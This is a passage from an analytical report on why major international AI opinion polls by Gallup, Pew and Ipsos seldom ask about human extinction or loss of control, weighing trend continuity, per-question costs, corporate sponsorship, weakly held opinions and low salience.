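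Gallup has taken this principle seriously from the start. Daily Research News Online reported that the company had committed to running the World Poll for 100 years. It quoted Jon Clifton, then the poll's deputy director, as wanting "everyone from a Manhattan socialite to a Masai mother" to hear the same question with the same meaning every time.

Adding a new question can also change how people answer the existing ones. If Ipsos asked about extinction just before asking whether AI products made people nervous, more people might say they did. But Ipsos could avoid this by putting the new question at the end.

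Surveys therefore have good reason to keep old questions for continuity, but this does little to justify leaving out new ones. Pew added questions about jobs and inequality to its global survey in 2026, and Lippert's report shows that the survey also asked again about awareness, concern and trust in regulators.

Pew changes its wording when necessary and tells readers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives American results since 2021 for the question about concern and excitement. The 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech, and Pew discloses this in a footnote. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, after Pew had dropped the description. It rose to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. The change in wording did not prevent Pew from measuring the later rise.

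Gallup's AI questions were new in 2026, so the need to preserve a trend cannot explain its choice of questions. Gallup wanted questions that would stay relevant as the technology changed, which is a reason to ask about extinction. Extinction will mean the same thing in 2036, when people may have forgotten today's chatbots.

### The cost of one more question

Gallup's *Comprehensive Global Research That Drives Strategic Leadership* describes a World Poll of more than 100 questions a year in over 140 countries and 145 languages. According to Gallup (2013), interviews took about an hour face to face and 30 minutes by telephone, usually with 1,000 people per country. If telephone interviews are still that long, 100 questions average 18 seconds each. At that rate, asking 1,000 people in each of 140 countries one more question would take about 700 hours of interviewing, not counting testing and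 translation.

American prices give a rough idea of what a survey question costs. SSRS charges $1,000 per question, for a sample of about 1,000 people, on its *Opinion Panel Omnibus*, a survey in which different clients buy questions. At that price per country, one question would cost $32,000 in the 32 countries of the AI Monitor and $140,000 in 140 countries. A World Poll question could cost much more, because interviewers visit people at home in many countries. Pew's global survey is also complicated to run. Poushter and colleagues explain that it combines telephone, face-to-face and online interviews directed by three organizations, including Gallup.

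These costs explain why surveys include few questions about AI, but not why pollsters chose those particular questions. A question about extinction costs about as much as one about whether AI makes people sad, and Gallup asks a separate question about each of several feelings.

Some of the surveys also have room for questions about catastrophe. In a 2024 survey for Google, Ipsos asked people in 21 countries how AI would affect creativity, productivity at work, public services and medicine, among other things, and the results fill about 36 pages. The cost is evidently not prohibitive either, since Ipsos has asked about rogue AI and AI weapons in 30 or more countries.

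### Microsoft, KPMG and Google

Three of the largest surveys involve companies with a commercial interest in AI. Gallup runs its AI questions in partnership with Microsoft. The University of Melbourne and KPMG jointly published the 47-country study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Ipsos conducts its 21-country survey for Google.

Sponsorship does not prove that a sponsor influenced the questions. Readers would need to know who drafted the questions and who had the final say, but there appears to be no public statement on this for any of the three surveys. Lau and Nugroho mention the partnership with Microsoft but do not describe what Microsoft did.

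Gallup's publicity shows that partners can influence a questionnaire. In *Topics in the World Poll*, Gallup tells prospective partners that they can add their own questions. The existing topics listed there include none about AI, which suggests that the AI questions came with the Microsoft partnership, although the list may be out of date. As early as 2014, Gallup's *What the Whole World Is Thinking* described outside organizations adding questions to create new global data. In *Establishing Thought Leaders*, Gallup also invites partners to build their "research agenda" with it.

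Microsoft may therefore have had a say in the questions. A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in learning who uses and trusts it, but much less reason to pay for a question about whether AI will kill everyone. There is no evidence that Microsoft acted on this possible motive.

Pollsters leave catastrophe out even when no AI company is involved. Pew is the best example. Its main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, and it takes no policy positions, yet its published global results on AI include no question about extinction or loss of control. The World Risk Poll, sponsored by a safety charity, asks only whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm.

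The sponsored surveys also include results that an AI company would not welcome. Gallup reported that negative emotions about AI outweighed positive ones in the United States, Microsoft's home market, and in Egypt and Palestine. Gillespie and colleagues found that 79% of people were concerned about negative outcomes, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses, and that 43% had experienced or witnessed some of them. They also found that 64% worried about AI content and bots manipulating elections.

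A sponsor that publishes unwelcome answers may still avoid asking unwelcome questions. A suspicious reader could point out that an advisory firm like KPMG can help its clients with privacy and cybersecurity, but no firm can sell them protection from extinction.

A more questionable item in Google's survey had respondents choose between AI innovation and protecting industries. Ipsos reports that 58% chose innovation and 41% chose protecting industries. The wording favors innovation, as Google presumably does, but Ipsos could have written it that way without pressure from Google.

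Ipsos asks different questions for different clients. For the Halifax forum, which is about defense, it asked about AI weapons escaping control. For the news agency Reuters, it asked Americans about danger to civilization, and *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported the result. For Google, it asked at length about using AI. The simplest explanation is that clients pay for questions about their own business, which would leave catastrophe out of many surveys without anyone trying to suppress it.

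### Opinions that people may not hold

Pollsters have good reason to fear recording opinions that people make up on the spot. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a Pew survey that asked about seven situations in which people find out that AI was involved in something, such as a song or a speech. Many Americans expressed no opinion either way. People without a view on an AI-generated song may also lack one on human extinction.

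Gallup's interviews provide some evidence against this. Many participants who had heard of AI but did not use it gave reasoned answers, and one Indian nonuser explained that AI tools improve with more training data. Lau and Nugroho call these impressions encouraging but want to check how well nonusers understand the questions in the full survey. Their caution is sensible because the sample was tiny and a person can know how AI learns without having an opinion on whether it will escape human control.

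The South African participant who feared that AI would kill people is a better example. The question asked about hope and worry and did not mention death, so the participant raised the idea himself. One man's answer can't show how common the fear is, and he may have been exaggerating. But it shows that at least some people think of this danger unprompted, and Gallup recorded it only because the interviewer let him answer in his own words.

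Offering a "not sure" option is a simple way to avoid forcing opinions on people. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 Americans about the pace of AI and gave them this option:

| AI is advancing | Share |
|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% |
| At about the right pace | 19% |
| Too slowly | 2% |
| Not sure | 16% |

Pew regularly asks about AI's effect on jobs. In its June survey, 14% of Americans were unsure whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, so they found the pace of AI about as easy to judge as its effect on jobs.

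Unsure respondents also don't seem to inflate the share who say AI is moving too fast. In the September AP-NORC poll, nearly everyone chose a substantive answer. Almost the same share said "too fast" as in Pew's poll, but more said "about right" and more said "too slow". The comparison is rough because the polls were seven months apart and used different samples, but it suggests that many undecided people choose a moderate answer when a poll gives them no easy way to avoid choosing.

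Pew already accepts some risk of recording weak opinions abroad. It reported the feelings of Kenyans who had never heard of AI, and it now asks people in 37 countries to predict AI's effect on jobs. It would be inconsistent for Pew to reject a question about extinction only because people may not have thought about it.

### Low salience

Gallup presents the World Poll as a source on the most important issues facing the world. In the poll that Jain describes, few American voters ranked AI among their top issues, so a pollster with room for 100 questions could reasonably decide that other subjects matter more to the public.

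List questions can only show how high a topic ranks if pollsters include it, but open questions don't have this limit. Pew Research Center (2025) let Americans describe the risks of AI in their own words, and a similar question abroad would show how many people think of catastrophe unprompted. Asking one would be expensive, though. Lion Poll's *Per-Question Costs*, a price list from an American university poll, gives $2,500 for an open question and $1,500 for a simple closed one. Researchers would also have to sort replies in dozens of languages.

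Pollsters do not require every subject to be salient. Gallup's World Poll asks whether people have a landline telephone and whether they approve of Germany's leadership, though few people outside Germany probably worry much about the latter. Gallup asks these questions because the answers are useful to someone, and answers to a question about extinction could be useful too.

Pollsters can also no longer assume that AI in general is a niche subject. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's 15-country poll, AI development ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries among people's concerns for the next five years.

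Timing may partly explain the omission. Gallup finished its test interviews in December 2025, and Ipsos conducted its AI Monitor in March and April, months before the warnings of September 2026. Both might write different questions today. However, the idea was not new, because Ipsos had asked Americans about a threat to civilization in 2023.

The omission makes Gallup's own results harder to explain. Gault notes that AI insiders have repeatedly told Americans in recent months that the technology could end all life on Earth. This could be one reason Americans feel unusually negative about AI. Diego-Rosell suggests that people who are already worried or stressed may react more negatively to AI, but he says the data can't separate this from a reaction to AI itself. A "yes" to "worried" also can't show whether the person had heard the insiders' warnings.

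### What Pew and Gallup ask Americans

Pew and Gallup ask Americans a wider range of questions than they ask internationally, but their published U.S. results include no questions about extinction. Translation and the cost of international fieldwork may therefore not be the only reasons their international surveys leave catastrophe out.

| Organization | Asked in the United States | Asked in many countries |
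|---|---|---|
| Pew | Pace of AI, control over AI in one's own life, risks in people's own words, jobs | Awareness, concern and excitement, trust in regulators, jobs and inequality |
| Gallup | Whether AI "threatens to harm humans and society", AI weapons, jobs, trust in businesses | Awareness, use, feelings, expected impact, trust in accuracy |

Gallup's question about harm is the closest to one about catastrophe. Gallup's *AI* reports that 49% of Americans saw AI as the latest in a long line of advances that people will learn to use, while another 49% saw it as very different from earlier technology and a threat to humans and society. BetaNews covered the survey in July 2025 in *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*.

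The second statement is too broad to measure belief in catastrophe, because mass unemployment would also harm humans and society. It also combines two claims, so someone who thinks AI is just like earlier technology, and that earlier technology did a lot of harm, has no suitable answer. Gallup nevertheless interprets the even split as a sign that Americans may not be convinced of "a threat to humanity", a stronger phrase than the one respondents saw.

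Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% saw it as just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. But in YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users were more likely than nonusers to be concerned about AI ending humanity. The polls were two years apart, but the contrast is a good reason to ask about extinction directly, since answers to a general question about harm may give the opposite impression of who is worried.

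Gallup has also asked Americans about military AI and found that their support for developing AI weapons depended on whether other countries developed them first. Its yearly survey with Bentley University covers more ordinary matters. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

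Cost and translation could explain why Pew asks only Americans about the pace of AI. But they don't explain why the published American results lack a question about extinction, which would need no translation and would cost little to add to an existing survey. A preference for subjects closer to daily life would better explain both sets of surveys, although neither organization has given this as the reason.

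Pew may also have asked about catastrophe and not yet published the answers. When it published results from its June 2026 survey, it noted that it had held back some questions. In October, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reported more results from that survey, including that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment.
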